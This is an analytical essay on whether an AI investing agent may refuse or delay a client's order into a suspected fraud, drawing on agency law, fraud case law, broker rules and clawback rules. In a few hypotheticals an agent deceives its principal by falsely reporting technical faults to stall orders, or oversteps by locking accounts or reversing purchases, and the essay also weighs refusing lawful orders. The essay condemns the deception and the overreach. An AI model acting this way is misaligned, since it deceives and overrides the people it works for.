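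An accuser's bet against a company isn't always a reason to ignore him, since someone who has found a real fraud also has good reason to make that bet. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (2024) describes a model in which companies suffer more after a fraud allegation if more of their shares had been sold short beforehand. Ogorodniks and Sirbu (2020) examined 940 American short-selling campaigns from 2010 to 2017 and concluded that the short sellers were well informed on average. In 12 per cent of the campaigns, the price fell sharply and then rebounded, which suggests manipulation. That figure is only a rough guide to how many accusations were false, because a price can recover for other reasons and a false accusation can do lasting damage.

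An accuser's record isn't enough either. Harry Markopolos, who was right about Madoff, accused General Electric in 2019 of a $38 billion accounting fraud (Tully, 2019, *The Most Fascinating Standoff in Corporate America*). He called it a bigger fraud than Enron and didn't expect the company to survive long (Fortune, 2019). The following year, GE agreed to pay a $200 million penalty for misleading investors about its power and insurance businesses (SEC, 2020, *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations*). The SEC's case was much smaller than Markopolos's, though, and the company survived.

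Mistakes become more serious when many people use the same AI model. If one agent wrongly avoids an honest company, the company won't notice. If 10,000 agents believe the same false report and each cancels a $1,000 purchase on the same morning, the company's shares lose $10 million of demand. The price may fall, which would hurt existing shareholders who then have to sell, and they are third parties too. A model used by millions of customers therefore needs better evidence before refusing to buy than a single broker would.

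### What the agent may do

An agent can have a good reason to refuse to buy without having a reason to stop the buyer from buying. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, part of which appears in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes that protect others. Such a contractor can turn down a job, but that doesn't entitle him to tear down what another contractor has built.

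Spector draws the same line in his discussion of Shiffrin. People can always have their own reason not to take part in somebody else's plan, and when they act on it, they decide only what they themselves will do. If they step in to change the plan, they exercise judgment over something that belongs to another person. An agent that declines to place an order leaves the buyer's money in his account and his other options open, but it takes the decision away from him if it locks the account or cancels an order he has placed elsewhere.

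That would also aim to prevent harm to others, but Mill's principle describes when society may use power, and societies normally leave its use to courts and regulators, which can hear both sides and correct their mistakes. Even they get cases wrong, as Wirecard and the DEBT Box freeze show. An agent acting alone on an analyst's report and a complaint has much weaker grounds for blocking anything. Its powers and duties under financial law are a separate question.

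Secretly delaying the order is worse than openly refusing it. Suppose the agent falsely reports a technical fault each month, hoping the scheme will collapse before the buyer notices. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that somebody has a right to, as clear cases of interference. The buyer would think he had bought, or was about to, and wouldn't know to place the order himself. He would also have no chance to show the agent it was mistaken.

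If the agent refuses to buy more in order to protect others, reversing earlier purchases would usually defeat that purpose. Selling the buyer's pumped-up tokens or withdrawing his $12,000 from a Ponzi scheme without asking him would protect him at other people's expense.

With a standing instruction, the agent also has to tell the buyer plainly, and in advance, that it won't place the order due on the first of the month and that he can place it himself. Otherwise he will assume that it is still buying. If the agent holds the only password to his account or is his only route into the market, refusing amounts to blocking him from buying until it hands over control.

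### Does refusing achieve anything if he can buy for himself?

If the buyer is certain to log in and place the order himself, the agent's refusal prevents no harm.

If the agent refuses, the buyer usually isn't certain to place the order himself. He may be busy, lose interest, or reconsider when he has to enter the amount. If there is a 90 per cent chance that he will order anyway, refusing prevents only a tenth of the expected harm in the Ponzi example, or $70 instead of $700. It also costs him only a tenth of the expected missed profit, or $4.50 instead of $45. Both amounts fall by the same proportion, so the probability of fraud at which the agent should refuse stays the same. But his annoyance at being refused doesn't fall, and if he is likely enough to order anyway, it outweighs the small amount of harm that refusing prevents.

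This point matters more for a standing instruction than for a single order. An agent that obeys will buy every month while the buyer does nothing. If it refuses, the buyer has to decide each month whether to make the purchase himself, and some people who would never bother to cancel a purchase would never bother to make one either.

When the buyer really is certain to buy anyway, the agent can appeal only to its own part in the wrong. Shiffrin thinks this is enough. In her example, you may refuse to buy cigarettes for a smoker because you don't want to contribute to his illness, even if you can predict that somebody else will buy them for him. Spector's point about consent counts against her there, because smokers choose to smoke, but not against an agent that refuses to help defraud strangers. Still, a small and easily replaced contribution makes an agent only slightly complicit, so this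 reason is weak by itself.

### The case for warning him and then obeying

Instead of refusing, an agent could warn the buyer clearly, check that he has understood, and place the order. This is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we may step in to give someone information or point out a mistake when his choice isn't fully voluntary, but if he then makes a voluntary choice, we must respect it. Placing the order also leaves responsibility with the buyer and avoids letting a few companies' models decide what millions of people can buy.

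Obedience may also preserve the buyer's trust. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which covers AI responses to vulnerable users, describes how overriding people's requests erodes their trust and encourages workarounds, while uncritical compliance neglects a duty of care. A buyer who feels that his agent is on his side may listen when new evidence comes out in month fourteen, but if he has switched to an agent that never argues, he may not hear about it.

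This could even make obeying better for other investors than refusing. Suppose the buyer would make twelve more purchases on his own if the agent refused. Suppose also that if the agent placed the next order and kept his trust, it would have a one in four chance of persuading him to stop after that purchase. Obeying would then prevent 11 × ¼ = 2.75 purchases on average, and refusing would prevent none. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how a refusal affects what buyers do next. An agent could also use this argument every month and never refuse anything.

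I would not rely on Feinberg's rule here, because it covers risks a person takes with his own welfare. The buyer can waive his own protection, but not that of the people who pay in after him. The argument from trust is better, and it is most persuasive when the evidence of fraud is weak, the purchase does little harm and the buyer is willing to talk. It is much less persuasive when the buyer admits he wants to prop up a small token's price until he can unload it on someone else.

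The agent could also end the automatic purchases but offer to prepare each order for the buyer to approve. The buyer would then decide every month with the latest evidence in front of him, and he would keep an adviser who disagrees with him. The agent would still be helping him buy, so this suits a buyer who honestly disbelieves the evidence better than one who is trying to keep the fraud going.

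## When does the law allow or require an agent to refuse?

An agent with a good moral reason to refuse may still have a legal duty to make the purchase. American judges often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 8.09, in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), requires an agent to comply with "all lawful instructions" from the principal about what the agent does on the principal's behalf. People may lawfully make terrible investments, so a human agent ordered to make the thirteenth purchase starts out with a duty to make it.

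The agent's duty to obey covers only lawful orders, so it doesn't apply if carrying out the order would be a crime or a fraud on somebody else.

Under section 3.10, an agent can also quit by telling the principal, whatever the two agreed beforehand, and its authority ends once the principal has notice. An agent that quits early may owe damages for breach of contract, but the principal can't force it to keep acting for him. An agent that stops buying without telling the principal has not quit, and the principal could hold it responsible for the missed purchases.

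Under Section 3.09, an agent loses its authority if changed circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the purchase. That might have justified a pause on the day the regulator sued, before the agent had reached the buyer. It gives the agent no grounds to refuse once the buyer has heard the news and told it to carry on.

Under section 7.01 of the Restatement, an agent is also liable for its own torts (civil wrongs, such as fraud or negligence), even if it commits them on a principal's behalf. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of a person hired to fight somebody, where both he and the person who hired him are liable for the damage. So if placing an order is itself a wrong against other investors, which it usually isn't, the agent can't defend itself by saying that the buyer insisted.

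### When does buying become taking part?

The law normally treats people who buy into a fraud as its victims. A buyer who knows about the fraud doesn't commit an offence just by buying, but his other actions or his purpose in buying can make him liable.

Recruiting is the clearest case. If he believes the product is a Ponzi scheme but tells his brother-in-law it is a sound investment, he is deceiving someone to get money into the scheme and may be committing fraud himself.

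Trading to support a price can also be illegal. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of trades that raises a security's price, or makes trading in it look active, if the purpose is to induce other people to buy or sell. Monthly purchases are a series. A buyer who disbelieves the evidence or merely hopes to sell in time doesn't have that purpose. But a buyer who wants to keep a small stock's price up until he can sell his shares is close to what the section prohibits. If he tells the agent this is his plan, his order is probably unlawful. The agent then has no duty to carry it out and may share the blame if it does.

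This section of the Act covers only securities. In February 2025 the SEC's staff took the view that typical meme coins are not securities, so the section may not apply to a buyer who props up the price of one. Other fraud laws still can. A Ponzi scheme usually has no market price to support, so someone who pays in to keep it going would more likely be charged with helping the operators.

### Could the agent be aiding and abetting?

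To show that someone aided and abetted a fraud, an American court generally needs three things:

1. Another person committed the fraud.
2. The defendant knew about it.
3. The defendant gave that person substantial assistance.

Liability for helping a fraud depends on who is suing. The SEC can act against anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a securities violation. Congress added "recklessly" in 2010. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that defrauded investors can't use the main federal securities-fraud provision against people who merely helped. Investors have to sue those people under state law, and many states require proof that the helper actually knew of the fraud.

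Suppose the product later turns out to be a Ponzi scheme, and another investor sues the broker that placed the thirteenth order. The first element is met. The second is doubtful, because in month thirteen the broker had read an allegation and a complaint but did not necessarily know that they were true. The SEC would have an easier case, since it could argue that the broker recklessly ignored an obvious danger. If the broker keeps buying after the operators plead guilty in month sixteen, it can hardly deny that it knew about the fraud.

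The third element is the hardest to prove. The broker carried out one routine order for $1,000, while Goliath Ventures took in $425 million. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for letting the Islamic State use their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. The court also considered knowledge and assistance together, so the less help someone gave, the more deliberate their involvement must have been. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but the court drew on general principles of aiding and abetting.

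A single purchase for a buyer who disbelieves the evidence is therefore very unlikely to make the agent liable. The risk grows if the buyer has said he wants to keep the scheme going, because the agent would then be helping on purpose. It also grows with the amount of money sent. If a broker's software carries out the same standing instruction for 10,000 clients, it sends the scheme $10 million a month, and the broker would find it harder to excuse the purchases as routine.

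### Philipp v Barclays: must a bank pay a fraudster?

English law clearly answers a similar question about banks. In 2018 criminals deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband Robin into moving £700,000 from her Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023). The couple thought these were "safe accounts". They went to a branch in person for each of the two payments, and the first time Robin falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before. Barclays phoned Fiona before sending each payment, and both times she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

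She later sued Barclays, arguing that it should have refused if it had reasonable grounds to believe that somebody was defrauding her. The High Court ruled for the bank without a trial. The Court of Appeal thought that a bank could owe such a duty and that a trial should decide whether Barclays did. In July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Barclays.

Her argument relied on *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, which says that a bank should not carry out a payment ordered by a customer's agent, such as a company director, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is stealing from the customer. Lord Leggatt explained that this rule is about authority. A company never authorises its director to defraud it, so the director's order isn't the company's order. Fiona Philipp had given the order herself and confirmed it, so Barclays had nothing to check.

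When a bank makes a payment, it acts as the customer's agent, and its duty to pay is "strict" if the account holds enough money. Unless the two have agreed otherwise, the bank must pay promptly, and refusing is a breach of contract. Whether the payment is wise is for the customer to decide. Lord Leggatt thought regulators, the government and Parliament should decide whether banks compensate victims, because it was a question of social policy. Parliament had just passed a law in June 2023 providing for compulsory reimbursement, but it doesn't cover international payments and would not have helped the Philipps.

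Fiona Philipp also argued that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money after learning of the fraud. The court allowed only this claim to continue, because deciding it required a fuller look at the facts.

The buyer in the example has a weaker complaint than she did, because he knows the evidence. If a bank has no implied duty to refuse a customer who has been completely deceived, it seems unlikely to have one towards a customer who has heard the warning and insists. The ruling also makes it risky for a bank to refuse a payment in order to protect other people. A British bank could not turn down his transfer because it might hurt the next recruit unless its contract or another rule of law allowed it. The judges considered only what Barclays owed its customer, since nobody claimed that the £700,000 had helped the criminals rob anyone else.

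### Rules that let firms delay a payment

A later change in British law, in force since 30 October 2024, lets banks and other payment firms delay certain domestic payments for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and need the time to contact the payer or somebody else. They must tell the payer about the delay. This would cover a payer in the Philipps' position if the money were staying in Britain, but it mainly gives a firm time to warn the payer, and the buyer has already been warned.

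American brokers can delay longer for some clients. FINRA's Rule 2165 covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), a firm that reasonably believes someone is financially exploiting such a customer can hold a trade or withdrawal for up to 25 business days. It can add another 30 if it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court. The total of 55 business days is about eleven weeks, so a firm could hold the order due on 1 March until mid-May.

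The same notice proposed a new Rule 2166, a "speed bump" for customers of any age. The firm would use the pause to talk to the customer, away from the fraudster's influence, and try to persuade him not to go ahead. FINRA first suggested a pause of up to five business days. On 13 August 2026 FINRA (2026) filed a version with the SEC that allows ten, and asked to raise the limit under Rule 2165 from 55 business days to 145, or about seven months. No decision on the filing appears among the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* entries from 15 October to 23 November 2026, so firms can't assume they have the new power.

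Firms and advocacy groups had asked for the longer pause, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026). But the head of one industry group warned against "months-long freezes" for customers who had done nothing wrong. FINRA acknowledges that some investors may feel that a delay's intrusion on their autonomy outweighs the protection.

Congress has been working on a similar measure for mutual funds. In June 2026 the House voted 414 to 2 for the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act, which would let funds freeze suspicious withdrawals by older and vulnerable investors (InvestmentNews, *House passes bipartisan bill to shield seniors from investment fraud*, 2026). The Senate later passed it unanimously. The bill would not affect the thirteenth purchase, but it could affect a client who tried to withdraw money from a legitimate fund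 to put it into a fraudulent one.

All of these measures protect the client, and they are paternalistic if the firm holds up his order when he already understands the risk. They are also optional, since FINRA's existing and proposed rules let a firm delay without breaking certain other FINRA rules but don't require it to. Any delay is temporary, so under the proposed rule the buyer's order for the first of the month could go through around the fifteenth, with another due two weeks later.

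### Rules that protect other people

An SEC trading suspension is different because it stops everyone from trading. The agency can suspend trading in a security for up to ten business days if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. In September 2025 it suspended trading in QMMM Holdings, a small Hong Kong advertising company whose shares had soared, citing possible manipulation by unknown people who were recommending the stock on social media. During a suspension, an American broker can't carry out the buyer's order, even if the buyer insists. The insiders can't sell to him, but ordinary shareholders can't sell either. This power is of little use against a Ponzi scheme, where there is no trading to suspend, or a token that the SEC doesn't treat as a security.

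Money-laundering law also exists mainly to protect the public. An American broker has to report transactions that total at least $5,000 if it suspects, or has reason to suspect, that someone is using the firm to help commit a crime. At $1,000 a month, the buyer's purchases reach that amount in five months. The broker doesn't have to refuse the order just because it has filed a report, but it is forbidden to tell him about the report. This limits how open an agent can be about its reasons, though it can still give him its honest view of the product and the purchase.

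Similar duties will not apply to many investment advisers until 2028. A rule requiring them to set up anti-money-laundering programmes was due to take effect in January 2026, but the US Treasury has postponed it. In Britain, the duty falls mostly on the bank that receives the deposit, because the buyer's savings become the proceeds of crime only when the fraudsters get them.

The widest power to refuse comes from ordinary contracts. American brokers commonly reserve the right to turn down any order. In January 2021 Robinhood stopped customers from buying GameStop and several other fast-rising shares, and some sued. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 2023 because the customer agreement allowed Robinhood to refuse transactions. Robinhood had restricted purchases because the clearing house that settles its trades suddenly demanded collateral, not to prevent fraud or protect customers.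 A broker with a similar clause could presumably turn down the thirteenth purchase to protect other investors. When FINRA proposed a five-day hold, it noted that some firms already used their contracts to hold suspicious transactions, sometimes for longer.

The law seldom requires a firm to refuse for the sake of other people. A firm can usually secure the right to refuse, but it has to write that right into its contract before a dispute begins.

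### Stanford v HSBC: who lost the £116 million?

If a firm should have refused and didn't, a court will award damages only if the claimant shows a loss. This proved surprisingly difficult in a case about the bank at the centre of Allen Stanford's fraud.

HSBC held accounts for Stanford's Antiguan bank and froze them on 17 February 2009, when news came out that the SEC had charged Stanford. The bank's liquidators argued that HSBC had seen many warning signs and should have stopped obeying him by 1 August 2008. Between those dates, about £116 million went from the accounts to customers cashing in their certificates: £80 million directly and £36 million through a bank in Toronto. The liquidators wanted HSBC to repay it. The customers had taken the money innocently, and the liquidators could not recover it from them under Antiguan law, as the UK Supreme Court's *Stanford International Bank Ltd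 (In Liquidation) (Appellant) v HSBC Bank PLC (Respondent)* (2022) recounts.

HSBC replied that even if it had broken its duty, Stanford's bank had lost nothing, because the payments reduced that bank's cash and its debt to those customers by the same £116 million. The High Court judge thought that this defied common sense, since the money would otherwise have gone to the liquidators to share among all the victims. The Court of Appeal disagreed with him, and so did the Supreme Court, by four to one.

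Lady Rose, who gave the main judgment, divided the investors into "early customers", who withdrew their money in time, and "late customers", who didn't. She supposed that the late customers would receive 5 pence for every pound they were owed. If HSBC had frozen the accounts in August, there would have been no early customers, and everyone might have received 12 pence. On those figures, the early customers gained 88 pence in the pound from HSBC's delay, or about £102 million. The late customers lost 7 pence in the pound. Their total loss must equal the early customers' gain, which implies that their claims came to about £1.46 billion. The payments therefore shifted about £102 million from the late customers to the early ones and left the company's balance sheet no worse.

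Lord Sales dissented. Travers Smith's *No loss in Quincecare duty case* explains that Stanford's bank was hopelessly insolvent by the time of the payments, and that he saw its interests as those of its creditors as a whole. Since the late customers were creditors and were plainly worse off, his approach is closer to how most people would describe what happened. But HSBC's customer was the company, and the majority would not let it claim for a loss that had fallen on some of its investors.

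Lord Leggatt thought it plausible that if HSBC had frozen the accounts in August, Stanford's bank might have gone into liquidation sooner and taken on fewer debts. This is the same harm as in the cash-flow example, on a much larger scale. But the liquidators had expressly given up that argument, so the court never decided whether the payments prolonged the fraud, and the case leaves open whether keeping a Ponzi scheme alive causes a legal loss. The case does show that victims of a fraud can't rely on a bank's duty to the fraudulent company to get their money back.

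The liquidators had also accused HSBC of dishonestly helping Stanford. The courts threw out that claim because the liquidators accepted that they could not identify any one person at HSBC who had been dishonest enough. A large organisation can have many warning signs in its files without any one employee having put them together.

### Who is responsible for an AI agent?

An AI agent makes this problem worse. It may be the only participant that has read the analyst's report, the complaint and the buyer's reply, and it can't be sued. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another, and courts don't recognise software as a person. One of its comments treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Any legal duty to obey or refuse the buyer therefore falls on people and companies, not on the AI system.

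The buyer is responsible for his own orders, including any he uses software to place in order to manipulate a price. The company that provides the AI system owes him whatever its contract promises, and it may be liable for carelessness or a defective product. If it gives him personal investment advice for a fee, it may also count as an investment adviser, with a duty to act in his interest. The broker has to follow FINRA's rules and the reporting rules whether a person or a program sent the order.

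When Robinhood runs the agent inside its own app, it is both the AI provider and the broker, so it has both the conversation and the order. When a customer connects an outside agent, the broker may see only an instruction to buy $1,000 of a stock, while the AI company has the conversation in which the buyer said he wants to prop up the price. A victim who sued the broker for aiding and abetting would struggle to show that it had the required knowledge. A victim who sued the AI company would have to show that someone there knew what the buyer had told the agent.

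*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems, and suggests that the law may need to change. Courts could treat whatever the model has read as the company's knowledge, but a company with millions of users would then be held to know a vast amount that no employee has seen. If courts don't, a firm could avoid knowing about a fraud by leaving the reading to software.

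### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders to do anything that would be illegal if a human did it, even when breaking the law would serve the user. They expect agents to become capable of such acts as their ability to do expert work grows.

Their argument starts from the ordinary law of agency. A principal who wants something illegal done normally has to find someone willing to do it, and that person can be punished. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical review, quotes their view that agency law assumes agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law". That obligation keeps principals from profiting by pushing harm onto others. Replacing a human broker with an obedient program removes the person who might have refused for fear of prison.

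O'Keefe and colleagues think the law could give AI agents duties without making them legal persons or giving them rights. Software has no money to pay damages, so such a duty would presumably matter as a standard for judging the companies behind it. A court could ask whether the agent broke the law, and then whether its developer took enough care to prevent that.

Several later works take up the idea. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies it to government, arguing that officials should not give an agent any power without proof that it will obey the law, even against instructions. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brings together more than thirty authors on the subject. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that it would be reckless to wait for a solution. It cites an old prediction, which has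 not come true, that society would reject autonomous agents until somebody could make them safe.

For the thirteenth purchase, a law-following agent would act much like a careful human broker. It would refuse the buyer who says he is holding up a stock's price until he can sell to somebody else. It would have no legal reason to refuse the buyer who thinks the regulator is wrong, because his order is lawful. A developer who wants the agent to refuse him too, to protect the next investor, has to give it a rule stricter than the law.

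The law may also be a poor guide when thousands of agents act at once. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that legislators did not write existing laws for billions of small decisions by AI agents, and that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI.

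## How does clawback change the buyer's own risk?

Clawback applies to money an investor has received, not money he has paid in, so the thirteenth purchase creates no clawback risk by itself.

The warning matters because it can expose later withdrawals to clawback. An investor who honestly takes money out before a scheme fails can usually keep it, up to the total he paid in. If he had notice of the fraud when he took the money, he may have to return all of it.

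### How can paying an investor be fraudulent?

In the United States, section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee cancel certain payments that a debtor (here, the failed scheme) made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. The trustee can do this if the debtor intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors (actual fraud), or if it was insolvent and got less than reasonably equivalent value in return, whatever it intended (constructive fraud). Section 550 then lets the trustee collect from whoever received the payment and from later recipients. Most states have similar laws that reach back about four years, and court-appointed receivers rely on those.

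Actual fraud depends on the operator's intent, not the investor's, and courts usually presume that intent. Under the "Ponzi scheme presumption", they assume that the operator's only reason for paying anyone was to defraud creditors. A trustee who proves that there was a Ponzi scheme has therefore proved actual fraud for the payments that kept it going.

Judge Steven Menashi questions this presumption in a separate opinion in the Second Circuit's *In Re Bernard L. Madoff Inv. Sec. LLC* (2021). Normally, if an insolvent company pays one creditor and leaves the others with nothing, the law calls the payment a preference, and a trustee can recover it only if the company made it within 90 days of the bankruptcy filing. The presumption turns the same payment into a fraudulent transfer and extends the period to two years. Menashi traces the words "hinder, delay, or defraud" to a 1571 English statute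 aimed at debtors who sold their property to friends for a nominal sum, took sanctuary where royal writs could not be enforced, and reclaimed the property once their creditors had given up. A Ponzi operator who pays an investor is not hiding assets in that way.

The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 2015 and requires a receiver to prove fraud for each payment. Several federal appeals courts accept it. Menashi himself applied it because nobody in the case had challenged it.

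### Money in against money out

Section 548(c) still gives an honest investor a defense. He can keep a payment he took "for value and in good faith," up to the value he gave. In a Ponzi scheme, that value is the money he paid in. The profits on his statement don't count, because the operators invented them.

The usual authority for calculating how much an investor must return is *Donell v. Kowell*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 2008. Robert Kowell was an innocent investor who had taken more out of a fraudulent scheme than he put in, and the court made him return the difference. Under this calculation, an honest investor owes nothing unless he received more in total than he paid in, and then he owes only the gain he received within the look-back period. The court refused to deduct the income tax Kowell had paid on his supposed profits.

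The same calculation determines who can claim against what is left. Madoff's trustee, Irving Picard, credits customers with the cash they deposited and subtracts the cash they withdrew. Some customers wanted him to use the balances on their last statements instead, but the courts refused because Madoff had made those balances up. The courts also refused to add interest or adjust for inflation, which can be hard on long-term investors. Someone who deposited $100,000 in 1988 and withdrew $110,000 in 2007 counts as a net winner of $10,000, although prices rose by about three-quarters in between.

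### Legacy Capital: buying more after a warning

The buyer's position is close to that of Legacy Capital, a British Virgin Islands company that invested only with Madoff. The details below are Picard's allegations, as the Second Circuit set them out, and no trial has tested them.

Rafael Mayer ran Legacy with his father. He also sat on a committee that oversaw the investments of Meritage, a hedge fund which had money with Madoff too. In October 2003 Meritage's manager, Renaissance Technologies, shared a report on Madoff with the committee. It found that the options market was too small for the trades he claimed to make, that many of his prices were improbable and that his trades had left no trace. Committee members emailed one another about the risk of fraud. In 2004 Renaissance decided to withdraw Meritage's money. Mayer, the only member who objected, persuaded the others to delay withdrawing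 half of it, and Legacy bought that half in July.

Legacy then asked Khronos, an accounting firm that Mayer had founded with his brother, to investigate Madoff. The brothers kept Khronos's other staff away from Legacy's account statements. Khronos concluded that the trades were "statistically impossible" and that Madoff's firm had no capable auditor.

Picard sued Legacy for $213 million that it had received from Madoff. About $79 million of that was profit, which Legacy gave back. They disputed the remaining $134 million or so, which was money Legacy had invested.

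The appeal also covered Citibank and an affiliate, which had lent money to a feeder fund and received at least $343 million in repayments. According to Picard, Citi's staff calculated in 2005 that Madoff's strategy could not have produced his returns. A managing director, Leon Gross, reached the same conclusion after Harry Markopolos asked him to look into it. Citi then insisted on a contract clause protecting it against fraud at Madoff's firm. But when its staff met Madoff in November 2006, they asked only for basic information about his business.

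The two sides disagreed about how much an investor has to know before he loses the good-faith defence. In 2014 a lower court, under Judge Jed Rakoff, had required "willful blindness", which means that the investor believed there was a high probability of fraud and deliberately avoided confirming it. Rakoff thought a stricter test would be unfair, since investors have no general duty to check up on their broker and may have no means of doing so. The Second Circuit overruled him in August 2021 and adopted inquiry notice, as six other federal appeals courts had already done. Its test has three steps:

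1. What suspicious facts did the investor actually know?
2. Would they have led a reasonable person in his position to investigate?
3. Would a diligent investigation have uncovered the fraud?

The court answered Rakoff that the first step depends only on what the investor actually knew, so an investor who has heard nothing has no duty to investigate. It also held that the investor must raise and prove his good faith, because he is the one who knows what he knew.

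The case then went back to the bankruptcy court. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Supplemental Stipulation and Order* (2025) shows that by June 2025 Picard and Legacy had agreed in principle to settle it together with a related suit, *Picard v. Mayer*. When Picard asked the court to approve the settlement, Lever (2025) reported in *Madoff Trustee Inks $15M Deal With Legacy* that it was for $15 million, covering both suits. That is about a ninth of the disputed $134 million. This suggests that a trustee who claims everything an investor received can end up collecting much less, though the parties could have had many reasons to settle after 15 years.

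The buyer's position looks worse than Legacy's in one respect, because he has had a regulator's complaint as well as an analyst's report. It's hard to see how a reasonable person could have both and not look further. His sincere disbelief isn't enough. The Second Circuit quotes a 1914 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, who held that a recipient's "personal good faith is not enough" if the circumstances would have made a reasonable man inquire. The buyer can point out that nobody pays $1,000 a month for something he thinks is worthless. That might persuade a court that he wasn't wilfully blind, but it doesn't explain why he didn't investigate.

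### What if an investigation would have found nothing?

Gary Magness had about $79 million in Allen Stanford's certificates. He got it out by borrowing against them in October 2008, four months before the SEC sued. In *Janvey v. GMAG*, a jury found that Magness had been on inquiry notice, but that an investigation would have been futile. The second finding is believable, given the trouble the SEC's own examiners had.

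The Texas Supreme Court held in 2019 that an investor with notice of possible fraud must investigate diligently to use the good-faith defence, even if he would have discovered nothing. A federal appeals court applied that holding in 2020 and ruled for Stanford's receiver. I think the Texas rule is better, because otherwise the better the operators hid their fraud, the more safely an investor could ignore warning signs.

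The rule may be different in the Second Circuit. The court first describes the third step of its test as whether a diligent inquiry "would have discovered" the fraud, and a few lines later as whether the investor conducted one. An investor in New York who made no inquiry could rely on the first version.

Either way, a buyer who wants to keep both his investment and his defence needs to investigate. He could find out who holds the assets, whether the auditor exists and whether the operators can answer the analyst's figures. Good answers would be evidence of good faith, but if the answers are bad and he carries on, he is in much the same position as Legacy after the Khronos investigation.

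### What losing the defence costs

The effect is clearer with a larger investor, who pays in $100,000 before the warning and $12,000 over the following year, then withdraws $130,000. The scheme files for bankruptcy between 90 days and two years later.

If a court accepts that she acted in good faith, she returns the $18,000 profit, keeps $112,000 and breaks even. If it doesn't, she may have to return all $130,000. She would then have a claim for the $112,000 she had paid in, like any other creditor. If the court allows the claim and creditors get 30 per cent, she receives $33,600 and loses $78,400 overall. The law firm Seward & Kissel advises recipients to raise the good-faith defence in their first response to a trustee's lawsuit so that they don't waive it.

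The table compares this with other things she might have done, using the same 30 per cent.

| What she did | Withdrawals she keeps | Paid on her claim | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped buying at the warning, withdrew nothing | $0 | $30,000 | −$70,000 |
| Kept buying, withdrew nothing | $0 | $33,600 | −$78,400 |
| Kept buying, withdrew $130,000 in good faith | $112,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Kept buying, withdrew $130,000 without good faith | $0 | $33,600 | −$78,400 |
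| The same, but the court rejects her claim | $0 | $0 | −$112,000 |
| Kept buying, withdrew $60,000 before the warning and $70,000 after it | $60,000 | $15,600 | −$36,400 |

If she loses the defence, she ends up exactly where she would have been if she had never withdrawn anything. She does better in the last row because good faith depends on what she knew when she received each payment, so a warning in month thirteen doesn't defeat the defence for a withdrawal she made in month six.

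Clawback makes it harder for a buyer to get out of a Ponzi scheme in time. He has to withdraw before the collapse, and the scheme then has to last another two years, or about four under most state laws. A scheme that a regulator has already sued is unlikely to last that long.

The same risk applies to someone who hears the warning and withdraws all his money the next day. He has stopped supporting the fraud, but he received that money with notice. Withdrawing may still be better for him than leaving it in, since the scheme might survive the look-back period or the trustee might not sue, but he shouldn't treat the money as safe to spend.

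Interest increases what an investor owes the longer a clawback case lasts. The Madoff Trustee's *Trustee's Thirty-Fourth Interim Report* (2025) lists the case against RAR Entrepreneurial Fund among its good-faith actions. A jury in that case awarded the trustee, Picard, $12.8 million. The judge added interest of 4 per cent a year from November 2010, which brought the total to nearly $18.9 million by September 2022. At that rate, an investor who owes $130,000 would owe another $5,200 for each year she contests the claim. Picard then sued Russell Oasis personally over money the fund had passed on to him, and they settled in 2025.

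Her own claim may also be delayed, because under section 502(d) a court doesn't allow the claim of someone who owes a clawback until she has paid it. The trustee could go further and argue that an investor who knowingly drew on other people's money should be repaid only after them.

### How much do creditors get back?

The 30 per cent is invented, and actual results vary a great deal. Madoff's customers have done far better. By the end of March 2026 Picard had recovered about $15.4 billion against $20.3 billion of allowed claims, according to the Madoff Trustee's *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (2026). Each customer with an allowed claim had received either the full amount or about 73 per cent of it, and everyone owed up to roughly $1.8 million had been paid in full. An allowed claim for $112,000 would therefore have been paid in full. On that result, our investor would have lost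 only interest and legal fees by losing the good-faith defence, but would have waited up to 17 years to be repaid.

The buyer shouldn't count on the protection Madoff's customers had, because investors in an unregistered crypto scheme don't get it. Madoff ran a registered brokerage, so the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, an industry-funded body, advanced up to $500,000 per customer account. It also paid about $2.8 billion in administrative costs that would otherwise have come out of the recoveries.

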